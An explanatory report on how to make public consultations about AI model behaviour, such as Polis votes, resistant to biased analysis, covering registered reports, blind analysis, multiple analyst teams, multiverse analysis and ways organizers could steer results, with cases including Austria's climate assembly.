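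A positive result can be sound, so researchers have also compared quality. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers rate papers from a set of 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. The registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria. The difference was large for rigour and overall quality, but too small to distinguish from chance for novelty and creativity. The comparison papers came from the same lead authors or journals, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). This makes it less likely that better researchers explain the difference, though a researcher may save the format for their best-planned projects. The Center also promotes registered reports, and the raters could sometimes tell which papers had used the format.

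Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, proposed a trial that would randomly select which studies go through early review. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (SIPS, 2026), a scoping review presented in June 2026, still describes the evidence in psychology as limited and suggests that the benefits may depend on the quality of the reviewing.

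Preregistration without review has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered, and didn't find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. This is a reason not to rely on a registry alone, though it doesn't prove that review makes the difference, because the studies differ from those in the other comparisons.

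The psychology results may not carry over fully to AI developers. Guaranteed publication helps academic organizers by removing the pressure to please a journal, but a developer can publish whatever it likes on its own website and mainly wants a favourable result. For a developer, the more useful parts of a registered report are probably the reviewers' power to change the plan and the public record of what happened to it.

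### From an election survey to a vote on AI

Researchers have already used the format to study public opinion. In 2015, nine political science journals launched a joint registered-report project based on the 2016 American National Election Studies survey, as Chambers and Tzavella recount. The researchers had to work around an election they couldn't postpone, much as a developer has to work around a launch date.

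Registered reports usually test hypotheses, whereas a public vote mostly measures opinion, but PCI Registered Reports accepts both kinds of study. Chambers and Tzavella give the example of a marine biologist who has no prediction about an ecosystem's health but states beforehand what to measure and which readings will lead to which conclusions. An organizer who sets a threshold for agreement before a public vote does much the same.

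A plan is harder to review before anyone has written the statements. In an ordinary Polis conversation, participants keep adding statements, so reviewers can approve only the rules for admitting them. They could try these rules on statements from an earlier conversation to see what gets rejected. The model plan in the previous section avoids the problem because 500 people write the statements before another 1,000 vote. Reviewers can then read the list and every rejected statement, and ask the organizer to restore some of the rejected ones.

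### A timetable of 26 weeks

In the standard process at PCI Registered Reports, the first round of review takes about four to eight weeks. Under scheduled review, authors first submit a one-page summary, and the editor books reviewers for a particular week at least six weeks later. The authors write the full plan in the meantime, and an organizer can also use those weeks to collect statements and run a pilot.

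| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The organizer submits the one-page summary, and the editor books reviewers |
| 2–7 | 500 people write statements; the organizer moderates them, runs a pilot and writes the full plan |
| 8 | Reviewers examine the plan, the statements and the rejected statements |
| 9–10 | The organizer revises the plan |
| 11–14 | Reviewers check the revision, the editor accepts the study in principle, and the platform registers the plan |
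| 15–16 | 1,000 people vote |
| 17–19 | The organizer runs the registered code, has outsiders test the model against the agreed statements, and submits the report |
| 20–25 | Reviewers compare the report with the plan, and the organizer makes corrections |
| 26 | The platform publishes its recommendation and the reviews |

The times for the second round and Stage 2 are estimates, since scheduling speeds up only the first round. The format delays voting by about eight weeks, since without review it could begin in about week 7. The organizer can post the report as a preprint in week 19, marked as awaiting review, so the public and the developer can read it before the final decision.

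PCI Registered Reports is free for authors and doesn't judge whether a question is important or new. Once it recommends a report, some journals will publish that report without further review. An organizer can also submit directly to a journal; more than 300 offered the format by 2022. *Nature Human Behaviour* assesses the importance of the question, while *Royal Society Open Science* assesses only its scientific validity. F1000Research's *Registered Reports* describes a third route, in which the publisher posts the plan before reviewers comment on it openly. This suits an organizer who wants public criticism of the plan, but campaigners could learn the threshold before voting starts.

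Some journals have not required authors to publish the approved plan. Chambers and Tzavella cite a 2018 analysis that found only half of 70 journals required it. By the time they wrote, the share had risen to 87% of journals with published policies. An organizer should choose a journal that requires publication, or readers will have to trust the reviewers to have checked the report against the plan.

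### Who should review the plan

Editors tend to look for experts in a study's subject, so an editor who receives a plan about chatbots may invite only computer scientists. The organizer should ask for at least four kinds of reviewer.

| Reviewer | On thresholds | On grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Social choice theorist | Would a statement with the same support pass if there were more groups? | Could someone change the groups by adding several versions of one background statement? |
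| Researcher on deliberation | Does the model's current behaviour win whenever people disagree? | Do the groups reflect lasting differences of opinion or the way the organizer presented the issue? |
| Statistician | If 80% of each group truly agrees, how often will the statement pass? | Would another sample of 1,000 people produce similar groups? |
| Member of an affected group | How much opposition from the people most at risk would block a statement? | Will the report show these people's votes separately? |

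The last question exposes a weakness in the model plan. Suppose 3% of the 1,000 voters are blind. Each voter sees 60 of the 300 statements, so each statement gets about six votes from blind people on average. The organizer could publish a finding about how a chatbot should describe images without knowing what blind users think of it. At Stage 1, a blind reviewer could ask for another 170 blind participants, which would raise that average to 40. The organizer would report their votes separately to avoid distorting the overall result.

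Members of affected groups may lack the time or training to review a long statistical plan for free. The organizer could pay them and have a statistician explain what each rule would do, then publish their comments with the other reviews. All reviewers should disclose any money they receive from AI companies. PCI Registered Reports bans reviewers from using AI to generate their reviews, which should keep a developer's model from being used to review a plan to measure opinions about that model.

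### When the product can't wait

Chambers and Tzavella concede that Stage 1 typically delays research by several months, and call this perhaps the format's greatest limitation. A developer may replace its model during that delay.

Reviewers can work faster when they have a reason to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Royal Society Open Science* and 11 other journals aimed to finish the first round of review in seven days. Nearly 900 scientists joined a network of reviewers, who were expected to report within 24 to 48 hours of accepting a request. AI developers could help pay for a similar network, provided someone else chose the reviewers.

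A developer could also have one plan approved for several votes. PCI Registered Reports allows this for long research programmes if researchers specify in advance which parts will become separate reports. The developer could then ask the public about each of its next three models under the same rules, with only one long wait for approval. The full plan would become public with the first report, so only invited samples should take part in the later votes.

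An organizer who opens voting before acceptance can still qualify, but the platform then requires stricter safeguards against bias, and fewer journals will automatically accept the study. The study is no longer eligible once the organizer begins to learn the likely conclusions. Polis shows results live, so that could happen on the first day.

If even a week of review is too long, the organizer can send the plan to four outsiders, give them three days and publish their comments. This doesn't guarantee that the results will be published or include a second review, but someone would probably notice a rule that requires 80% agreement for demands for change and only a simple majority for praise.

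### Confidential plans and unwelcome results

A developer may not want competitors to read about an unreleased feature. PCI Registered Reports can keep an approved plan private for up to four years, or until the authors submit the final report or withdraw. Reviewers still see the plan, so the developer may prefer to ask about a type of behaviour, such as remembering past conversations, without naming a product.

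The platform registers only the plans it accepts and keeps its reviews of rejected plans confidential. A developer could submit a biased plan, have it rejected, and run the vote anyway without telling anyone about the criticism. To prevent this, the organizer can deposit the first draft with a public registry on the day it goes to the reviewers.

A study is harder to bury after acceptance. If the authors withdraw it, the platform makes the plan public and states the reason. They generally can't withdraw part of a study and publish the rest. If they miss the agreed deadline by six months and stop answering messages, the platform treats the study as withdrawn. But these rules bind the authors, not the sponsor they may depend on for the data. The contract should therefore give the organizer the raw votes and the right to publish them without the developer's permission.

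No journal can make a developer act on the result. One way to commit the developer earlier is to adapt the funding partnerships that PCI Registered Reports offers. In these partnerships, a funder and the platform review a plan at about the same time, and if both approve it, the funder awards the money together with the acceptance in principle. A developer could sign its adoption rule at that point, and the organizer could open voting only after the developer has signed. A developer that objects to the threshold would then have to say so before voting began.

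## Independent analysis: blinding, second teams and running every defensible version

Reviewers can improve a plan and check that the organizer followed it, but they see only one team's analysis, so they can't tell whether other competent analysts would have drawn the same conclusions from the same votes. The organizer can find out by giving the votes to outside teams, or by running every reasonable version of the analysis and comparing the results. It can also make biased choices harder by hiding from its analysts whom each choice would help.

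### Blind analysis

In a blind analysis, the analysts work on altered data, so they don't know their results until they have nearly finished. In an essay summarized by Stanford News (2015), the psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter (2015) called for more fields to adopt the method. According to *Flexible Yet Fair*, an article on blinding in experimental psychology, it takes at least two people: a data manager who alters the data and an analyst who designs the analysis.

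For a public vote, the procedure could look like this:

1. The data manager replaces the text of every statement with a random code and removes the order in which the statements arrived.
2. The data manager picks half of the statements at random and swaps the agreements and disagreements on them.
3. The analyst uses the altered votes to decide whom to exclude, how to treat passes, and how to form groups, then deposits the finished code with a registry.
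4. The data manager runs that code on the real votes and publishes whatever comes out.

Swapping the votes doesn't change the groups. If one person agreed (1) and another disagreed (−1), their votes are two apart both before and after the signs change. *K*-means uses only distances between people, so it forms the same groups. The analyst can see how many people passed on statement 117, but not what it is about. Most Polis statements attract more agreement than disagreement, so the analyst may guess which ones the data manager swapped, but that doesn't reveal their content.

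In an earlier example, an organizer left out passes for ten statements that described the model's current behaviour but counted them for ten that demanded change. An analyst who sees only codes in place of the statements can't do this, because the codes don't show which statements belong to which group.

Blinding also gives the analyst some freedom that a preregistered plan doesn't. Suppose 40 people agreed with every statement they saw, and the plan has no rule for this. An analyst who doesn't know which statements their votes helped can reasonably decide whether to exclude them. The organizer could register the rules it can foresee and decide the others during the blinded stage.

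MacCoun and Perlmutter see two obstacles to blind analysis. The first is that the altered data must still have the features analysts need. Merging duplicate statements requires reading them, for instance, so people who see the text but not the votes would have to do it. The second is that researchers have little reason to adopt a method that makes welcome results harder to get. A developer has even less reason, so an outside body may have to require blinding.

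The main burden of blinding is the data manager's time. Blinding is impossible if the analyst has watched the results arrive live on Polis. It also doesn't fix a rule that everyone knows is unfair, such as a very high threshold that leaves the model unchanged whenever people disagree. MacCoun and Perlmutter themselves want researchers to test how well different blinding methods work instead of assuming they work.

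### Twenty-nine teams and the red cards

The psychologists Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann reported that people with noble-sounding German surnames, such as König (king), had better careers. A sceptical colleague, Uri Simonsohn, asked for their data and got the same result when he repeated their analysis, but the effect disappeared when he used a better method. The case, which Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) recount themselves, shows that rerunning the registered code isn't enough, because that only confirms that the code produces the published numbers.

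They then recruited 29 teams to test, using the same data, whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams described their methods, and the organizers circulated the descriptions without names or results. Everyone rated the methods and commented on three of them, and the teams could revise their own before sharing any results.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn and colleagues, 2018), twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine didn't. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight tendency in the other direction, to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Between them, the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other player characteristics, such as position.

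Teams agreed even less in a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau and colleagues, 2022), in which 73 teams tested whether immigration undermines public support for social policy. No two teams made the same major decisions or got the same set of numbers. Breznau and colleagues catalogued the decisions but could explain less than 2.6% of the total variation in the numerical results. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs also explained little.

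Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and asked for a yes or no on each of several hypotheses. The teams' answers were mixed. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a more recent study with several analysts, reports that this was partly because the teams used different software and different corrections for running many tests. An organizer who declares each of 300 statements agreed or not agreed is also giving yes-or-no answers, and small differences in method can reverse those near the threshold.

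### What disagreement between teams shows

*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) considers it an exaggeration to conclude from these studies that analysts can get any result they like. The immigration study had two measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering areas from pensions to housing, so the teams were testing several hypotheses. If one team found less support for public housing and another found no change in support for pensions, their results wouldn't contradict each other.

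*Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* reports that sociologists who reanalysed the red-card study found four interpretations of its question and blamed the spread in results on this lack of clarity. Other researchers found that results were more similar among the teams whose methods their peers trusted more. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, also attribute part of the variation to avoidable pitfalls.

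It is also hard to say how large the spread usually is. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* found only three such studies in the social sciences with estimates on a common scale, covering five hypotheses in total. It had to leave out five others, including the studies of brain scans and immigration.

In a public vote, the question "Do people want the AI to give medical advice?" is just as open to interpretation. One team might report the share of all participants, another the share of those with an opinion, and a third the share in the most reluctant group. Their answers could differ widely without any team making a mistake, so the organizer should state exactly which quantity it wants. Any remaining disagreement shows that the conclusion depends on choices competent people make differently, but not that all the choices are equally good or that the organizer was biased.

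Agreement between teams is also limited as evidence, because they all use the same votes. If moderators removed the most critical statements beforehand, 29 teams can agree on a wrong result. Silberzahn and Uhlmann acknowledge the same problem in their own study, where nobody considered whether a player's skin was darker than his team-mates'.

### Hiring second teams

*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* describes the basic approach as employing several analysts and letting each choose a method. An organizer could give outside teams the raw votes and the exact question, but not its own results. The teams would exchange methods before exchanging results, as in the red-card study. Each team would then mark every statement as passed, failed or undecided.

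Using more outside teams makes a disputed conclusion easier to detect. If 30% of competent teams would reject a statement that the organizer counts as agreed, the chance that at least one outside team rejects it is 30% with one team, 66% with three and 83% with five. The teams should also come from different institutions. In the study of marital status, the only two analysts who used a particular statistical model worked at the same institute.

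Silberzahn and Uhlmann had no budget and recruited their analysts through two tweets and a Facebook post, but they warn that the method takes a huge amount of work for one question. They expect results to vary less when the data are simple, so two or three paid teams may be enough for a straightforward vote.

The registered analysis should remain the official result even if the outside teams disagree with it. Otherwise the organizer could commission several analyses and adopt the one it prefers. The report should print the outside teams' verdicts next to the official one.

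### One vote, 144 versions

An organizer can also run all the defensible versions itself. Steegen and colleagues named this multiverse analysis in 2016. Here is a small one for a vote on AI behaviour:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Moderation | Remove only abuse; also remove duplicates; also remove what the model can't do |
| Number of groups | 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| Score | Overall share; adjusted product of the groups' agreement; weakest group's agreement |
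| Threshold | 60%, 65%, 70% or 75% |

This gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 144 versions. The adjusted product is the *k*th root of group-aware consensus (without smoothing), where *k* is the number of groups. Taking the root means a threshold doesn't become harder to reach just because there are more groups.

Suppose 1,000 people in five equal groups vote on "The AI should not give its own opinion on political questions", and an analysis with fewer groups merges some of these five. The scores are as follows.

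| Groups | Agreement in each group | Overall share | Adjusted product | Weakest group | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85%, 62.5% | 76% | 72.9% | 62.5% | 8 of 12 |
| 3 | 90%, 82.5%, 62.5% | 76% | 77.4% | 62.5% | 9 of 12 |
| 4 | 90%, 85%, 80%, 62.5% | 76% | 78.6% | 62.5% | 9 of 12 |
| 5 | 90%, 85%, 80%, 75%, 50% | 76% | 74.5% | 50% | 7 of 12 |

Each row covers 12 versions, since there are three scores and four thresholds. The statement passes in 33 of the 48 versions. In a real analysis, the code would form new groups under each moderation policy, but if the groups are the same under every policy, the statement passes in 99 of 144 versions, or 69%.

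The report could then list every statement like this:

| Statement | Passed | Failed | Removed | What changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI must always say that it is a machine | 144 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| The AI should not give its own opinion on political questions | 99 | 45 | 0 | Mainly the score |
| The AI should remember what I told it last month | 96 | 0 | 48 | Only moderation |
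| The AI should tell people how to vote | 0 | 144 | 0 | Nothing |

The political statement and the one about memory pass in almost the same share of versions, 69% and 67%, but for unrelated reasons. At least 80% of every group wants the AI to remember, so that statement passes unless moderators have removed requests the model can't fulfil. The political statement passes in all 48 versions that use the overall share, 42 of those that use the adjusted product and only 9 of those that use the weakest group. Readers who see only the percentages would miss this, so the report should break the results down by analysis choice.

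### Why the versions shouldn't vote

Counting versions gives a weak choice as much weight as a strong one. If few experts would accept a 60% threshold, it seems wrong for a quarter of the versions to use it. The count also contains duplicates, because the overall share ignores groups and so gives the same result for all four choices of the number of groups. Counting such versions once lowers the political statement's share from 69% to 58%.

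An organizer could exploit this by adding versions that favour its preferred result. Adding thresholds of 50% and 55% would make the same statement pass in 78% of versions without any change in the votes.

Reviewers could set weights before the vote. If they gave half the weight to the weakest-group score and a quarter to each of the other two, the political statement would get 56%. This would make the judgement visible, but other reviewers might choose different weights, so the weights would also be open to dispute.

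A better solution is to use the registered version alone to decide whether a statement is a conclusion, instead of treating the share as a probability or a vote. The other versions then show how much the result depends on the choice of version. If a statement passes in all 144, the weights make no difference. If it doesn't, the report should name the choices that reverse the result, so readers can judge whether those choices are reasonable. People with opposing views should agree on the list of versions before voting starts, because one absurd version could make every conclusion look fragile.

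A computer can run the versions quickly, but people have to apply each moderation policy to every statement. Some choices also can't be varied afterwards. A statement that a moderator rejected before anyone saw it has no votes to analyse. An organizer who wants to compare moderation policies therefore has to put every statement that any of the policies would allow to the vote, then remove statements during the analysis.

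### The open votes from Anthropic's experiment

The public votes from Collective Constitutional AI would suit a multiverse analysis well. No independent reanalysis seems to have appeared, though one may exist.

The published scores suggest that a reanalysis would be worthwhile. Huang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.723, and the median score was 0.70. If two groups agree equally, a statement needs 85.0% agreement in each to reach the cut-off and 83.7% to reach the median. The difference is less than one and a half percentage points, so a different pass rule or grouping could plausibly move a number of statements across the cut-off. A reanalysis could list the principles that stay in the constitution under every reasonable rule.

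### Austria's climate assembly

Two universities evaluated a public process that combined Polis with a citizens' assembly. In the assembly, 84 Austrians met over six weekends in 2022 to recommend climate policies. Between the fourth and fifth weekends, the organizers opened five Polis conversations, in which 5,000 to 6,000 people took part.

The evaluation of Austria's Klimarat began in November 2021, according to the University for Continuing Education Krems, two months before the first weekend, so the evaluators could question members on arrival. For *Evaluation Report of the Austrian ‘Klimarat’*, Praprotnik, Ingruber and colleagues (2022) surveyed the members three times, interviewed eight of them and polled the public twice. At the start, 59% of members were very worried about climate change, compared with about a quarter of the public. At the end, 16% of members said they had felt pressure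 to see the issue from a certain perspective. An organizer would have had little incentive to look for either result.

The interviewed members liked the idea of consulting the public, but complained that even reading the many contributions took far too long. Praprotnik and colleagues didn't analyse the Polis votes. The other university, BOKU, based its *Evaluation Report of the Austrian Climate Citizens' Assembly* (2022) on documents, observation, interviews and media coverage. These methods can show how members used the Polis results, but not whether another analysis would have produced different results.

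Paice and Rausch helped bring Polis into the process, which they describe in *Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public*. Moderation was light at first but became stricter partway through because the public relations team thought there were too many duplicates. The team then spent three days condensing Polis's automatic reports into short summaries for the members. To test these decisions, an evaluator would need the rejected statements, the time of each rejection, and the full reports to compare with the summaries.

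The organizers also collected no demographic data. Web statistics placed about 3,500 of the 6,267 users in Vienna, but nobody can tell from the votes whether Viennese participants wanted different policies from the others.

The assembly's own decision rule is easier to examine. It adopted a recommendation unless at least ten members raised a "justified serious objection", meaning an objection that the recommendation contradicted the goal of climate neutrality by 2040 or the assembly's manifesto. All the recommendations passed. The organizers had planned for 100 members, so if they meant ten objections to represent a tenth of the assembly, the limit for 84 members should have been about eight. The assembly's final report documents the objections, so outsiders can check whether the lower limit would have blocked any recommendations.

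Outsiders can still use some of the Polis data. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses three of the five conversations to study ambiguity in policy proposals. It keeps only the statements that moderators accepted and takes Polis's two groups as given. It estimates each group's size from the largest number of votes the group cast on any one statement, which is too low if no statement got a vote from every member. Outsiders usually can't reproduce Polis's original groupings from exported data, so they can't do a complete check with the open votes alone.

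Even simple arithmetic can reveal errors. Paice and Rausch give the same number of votes, 263,065, for the conversations on food and mobility. But they also report that 3,142 people voted on mobility, casting an average of 95.24 votes each, which comes to about 299,000. Only 299,000 fits their total of 833,000, so they probably used the food figure for mobility by mistake.

The Krems evaluation contains a more important contradiction. Praprotnik and colleagues report that 59% of the 58 members whose answers they could link, or about 34 people, became less worried about climate change. None of those people can have been "very worried" at the end, since that was the top of the scale. But 64% of the 70 members who answered the last survey were very worried, which leaves only about 25 who weren't. The researchers may have swapped the figures for "less worried" and "no change", but their summary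 still states that concern decreased. A second analyst with the raw answers could have caught the problem before publication.

### Who pays, who sees the data and who may publish

The ministry that organized the Austrian assembly paid half the cost of the evaluation, and the European Climate Foundation paid the other half. In Luxembourg, the government commissioned the Université du Luxembourg's *Evaluation report of the 2022 Luxembourg Climate Citizens' Assembly (Klima Biergerrot-KBR)* (2024). Evaluators who hope for another contract have a reason to soften their criticism. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the Krems evaluators published some awkward ones.

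A developer can pay for an independent analysis without choosing the analysts. It could give a fixed sum to a university or foundation before voting opens and let that body appoint them. The developer shouldn't be able to dismiss the analysts or withhold money once results exist. Analysts with no financial ties to AI companies would be preferable, but they may be hard to find, so the report should at least disclose any ties.

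The analysts need more than the final table of percentages. They should receive:

- every vote, with a code for the participant and the time
- every submitted statement, including rejected ones, with the reason and time of rejection
- the votes of excluded participants and the rule that excluded them
- the software version, settings, and a log of earlier runs
- the original wording of statements that somebody merged or edited

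The contract should also give them the right to publish. The developer could have two weeks to point out factual errors and private information, but no veto over the conclusions. If it disagrees, it can publish a reply.

Privacy is a valid reason to restrict access, and removing names isn't always enough. Ten votes with three possible answers each can form 59,049 patterns, so among 1,000 participants, someone who knows how a colleague voted on ten statements may well be able to find that colleague's row and read their other answers. Adding age and postcode makes this easier. Rejected statements can also contain private details, which may be why moderators rejected them.

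Analysts can link a person's answers across surveys without knowing the person's name. Members of the Austrian assembly wrote an abbreviation of their own on each questionnaire, which let the evaluators do this. For a vote on AI, the organizer could publish the counts for each statement and group, leave out very small groups, and let the appointed analysts work with individual votes on a secure computer. The analysts would agree not to identify anyone, and a privacy officer who doesn't work for the developer would check their tables before release. If the developer's staff made that check, they could use privacy as a pretext to hold back an unwelcome result.

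## How results can be steered even under a registered plan

Someone judging a finished process usually has a registered plan, a report and perhaps the votes. If the report matches the plan, the organizer probably didn't choose its rules after seeing the results. But the plan may be so loose that almost any report would match it. The organizer may also have run other votes without telling anyone, or have known the likely answers well enough to register the rule that suited it.

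### Loose plans and silent changes

Psychologists who register a plan rarely follow it exactly, and they usually don't disclose all their changes. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined 38 plans behind articles that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They excluded 11, four because they couldn't establish which document was the final plan and seven because basic details were missing. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The remaining 24 each had at least one change that wasn't fully disclosed, most often to the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

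Many of these changes were probably innocent. Some authors told Claesen and colleagues that reviewers had asked for changes, or that a step such as removing duplicate IP addresses was too routine to mention. But readers can't judge whether a change was innocent if they don't know about it.

Larger studies found the same problems. *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, which covers 300 studies, reports that plans often lack detail and that researchers often change them without disclosing it. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 plans with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, 57% added a new one and 18% reversed the direction of one. The organizer of a public vote could similarly leave out a registered analysis with an embarrassing result and add a new one with a flattering result.

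Vague plans make changes hard to detect. One plan in Claesen and colleagues' sample listed possible variables for a statistical model but didn't specify the exact model. The published model was compatible with that list, so Claesen and colleagues couldn't count it as a change. Similarly, an organizer who promises to report "statements with broad support" could choose almost any threshold for support without departing from the plan.

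Economists often register a study without attaching an analysis plan. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials. Only 83 of the trials counted as preregistered, and only 44 of those had an analysis plan. In one analysis, they compared how many results fell just above and just below the usual cut-offs for statistical significance. Too many just above would suggest that researchers had adjusted their analyses, or that journals preferred significant results.

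Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registration alone reduced either problem. Trials with an analysis plan did show less of both, at least around the 5% cut-off. More careful researchers may be more likely to write such plans, though, and they warn that the benefit might not last if plans became compulsory. They also call their study exploratory, because they can't prove that they posted their plan before starting the analysis. For a public vote, this suggests that a registration number gives little assurance until someone has checked that the entry contains a rule for each step.

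### Who corrects the report?

Medicine has required registration for longer, but published trials still depart from their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. The trials correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary outcomes that researchers had specified beforehand. On average, each trial also added 5.4 outcomes without saying they were new. Openly declared changes didn't count as errors.

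The team sent the journals correction letters about 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *JAMA* rejected every letter, as did the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which explained that it uses its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report. So readers may never hear about errors in a report, even when outsiders find them by comparing it with its plan.

The same check works for a public vote. Two people separately list every result the plan promised and look for each one in the report. They then look for every reported result in the plan. The check took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. The warning signs are missing results and new results that aren't labelled as new.

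A psychology study in Claesen and colleagues' sample shows how to report a change to the plan. The researchers excluded four people who clearly hadn't followed the instructions, said that the plan didn't include this exclusion, and reported that keeping those people would not have changed the results. For a vote on AI, critics also need somewhere to publish corrections without the organizer's permission, such as a comment page at the registry.

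### Votes that never reach a report

An organizer can follow every plan and still mislead people by running several votes and publishing only one. If each vote has a 20% chance of producing a flattering result by luck, five votes give a 67% chance of at least one, and ten give 89%. Readers of the published vote will see a dated plan and a report that matches it, but neither will show them that the other votes took place.

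This is hard to study because there is little record of the missing votes. The closest evidence is about results missing from published experiments. Brodeur and colleagues cite research by Franco and colleagues (2016), who compared publications with a database of registered social science experiments. About 40% of the studies left out at least one experimental condition, and about 70% left out at least one outcome from the questionnaire. Franco and colleagues could find these omissions only because a record existed outside the publications.

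A good plan requires a pilot, so an organizer who dislikes a vote's result can also hide that vote by calling it a pilot afterwards and starting again. Possible signs of this are a pilot nearly as large as the main vote, or registry entries by the same organizer that never led to a report.

The remedy is a public list of every vote, including pilots. Before recruiting anyone, the organizer adds an entry with the date, the topic, the planned number of participants and whether the vote is a pilot. Within six months after voting ends, the organizer adds the results or explains why there are none. A developer could keep the exact questions confidential for a while, but would still have to disclose that the vote exists.

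The company that recruits participants could confirm the list once a year, since it knows how many samples it supplied. A developer could get around this by polling its own users, so a named executive should also sign a statement that the list is complete. Secret votes would still be possible, but an executive who hid one would have to lie in writing, and a former employee could expose the lie.

### Registering the rule that will win

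An organizer who can forecast the votes can work out which reasonable rule will give the result they want, register that rule and follow it exactly, without hiding or changing anything.

Imagine that a developer expects the answers below, based on earlier polls. The larger group contains 60% of the voters.

| The AI should... | Does it now? | Larger group | Smaller group | All voters | Rule A: 70% of all voters | Rule B: majority in each group |
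|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| add a warning to every answer about health | Yes | 96% | 44% | 75.2% | Passes | Fails |
| refuse to write sexual content | Yes | 97% | 42% | 75.0% | Passes | Fails |
| remember what I told it last month | No | 66% | 58% | 62.8% | Fails | Passes |
| answer the question before adding caveats | No | 62% | 60% | 61.2% | Fails | Passes |

If the developer registers rule A, it can report that the public supports both current behaviours and neither change. A campaign group with the same forecast could register rule B and report the opposite. Both rules are defensible, since A requires broad support and B protects the smaller group. The forecast doesn't have to be exact, because all eight verdicts would stay the same if agreement in each group were within five percentage points of it.

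Such forecasts can come from earlier polls or from the pilot. A developer could also have a language model answer as a thousand imaginary participants, which costs little and involves no recruitment company that could reveal the developer had done it.

These simulated participants don't have to be very accurate to help a developer choose a favourable rule. Suppose 40 statements describe a model's current behaviour, and 28 would pass under one rule but only 12 under another. A developer using a simulation that gets 30% of the verdicts wrong would still pick the more favourable rule about 92% of the time if the mistakes are independent, because many of them cancel out. If the mistakes mostly lean the same way, the success rate could be much lower. The developer can test the simulation on published votes from an earlier process, but the model behind it may have been trained on those votes, so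 a good score doesn't guarantee a good forecast for new statements.

An organizer can also use a model's predictions to choose which statements people vote on. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes an experiment in which the developers of Polis had Claude write new statements that were likely to win consensus, based on a 2018 Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They couldn't put these statements to the residents, so the experiment doesn't show how well Claude had predicted the residents' views. But an organizer who seeded a vote with statements like these could increase the apparent agreement without changing the counting rule.

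Comparing the plan with the report won't reveal any of this, but a reader can check whether the organizer used a different rule in its previous votes and whether the main result disappears under another ordinary rule. The organizer should also deposit all its earlier polls, pilots and simulations on the topic with the plan, so that outsiders can calculate which rules the forecasts favoured.

### Taking the choice of rule away from the organizer

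An outside panel could choose the rule before anyone has written the statements, when the rule's effect on the results is hardest to forecast. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They think decisions about how much weight to give each group's preferences in AI development should themselves be democratic, and suggest a deliberative council advised by experts.

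Panel members have preferences too, and can guess that a high threshold will protect current behaviour. The panel should therefore include people who want the model to change and people who don't, and the developer shouldn't appoint them.

The panel could also approve several rules and use a public source of random numbers to pick one after voting closes. Nobody could then tailor a forecast or campaign to a single rule. But an organizer with influence over the list could still improve its odds. If two of three rules favoured it, it would have a two-thirds chance of getting one of them. In the example above, a coin toss would decide between two opposite headlines, which would be hard to justify to voters.

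Reporting the results under several rules, as in a multiverse analysis, avoids that problem. The report on the four statements would show that none of them passes under both rules, and that the two groups disagree strongly about warnings and sexual content. This is less exciting than either headline but more informative. One official rule should still decide the conclusions, so it is probably best for a panel to choose that rule and for the report to print the results under the other rules next to the official ones.

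Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, suggest using the votes themselves to choose. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, is for people who rank a set of options:

1. List the acceptable rules.
2. Split the voters into two random groups.
3. Apply each rule to both groups, and count the pairs of options that the two results put in opposite orders. A tie in either result counts as half a disagreement.
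4. Repeat this with many random splits, and choose the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

The method treats a rule as unreliable if its result depends heavily on which half of the voters took part. For example, a third of voters might rank three options A, B, C, a third A, C, B, and a third B, C, A. One rule orders the options by first places, of which A has two thirds, B one third and C none. Another orders them by last places, fewest first, but each option has exactly a third of these. When the voters are split randomly into halves, the numbers of last places therefore differ only by chance, and of any two options, the one with more in one half has fewer in the other. With at least six voters, the two halves disagree on average on at least 1.5 of the three pairs of options under the last-place rule and on at most 1.31 under the first-place rule, so the method chooses the first-place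 rule.

Berker and colleagues also tried this on 25 city elections in the United States. In 21 of them, at least one rule produced no disagreement between the halves, but it wasn't always the same rule. The voting method the cities had used was sometimes the least consistent.

For a vote on AI, though, consistency can conflict with fairness. If 200 people vote on a statement, each random half contains about 100 votes, but only about 40 from a group that makes up 40% of voters. The smaller group's agreement rate varies more by chance, so rule B tends to look less consistent than rule A just because it protects a smaller group. A 99% threshold could look perfectly consistent because both halves would produce the same empty list. Berker and colleagues penalize ties to prevent a similar trick, and an organizer would need to penalize empty lists.

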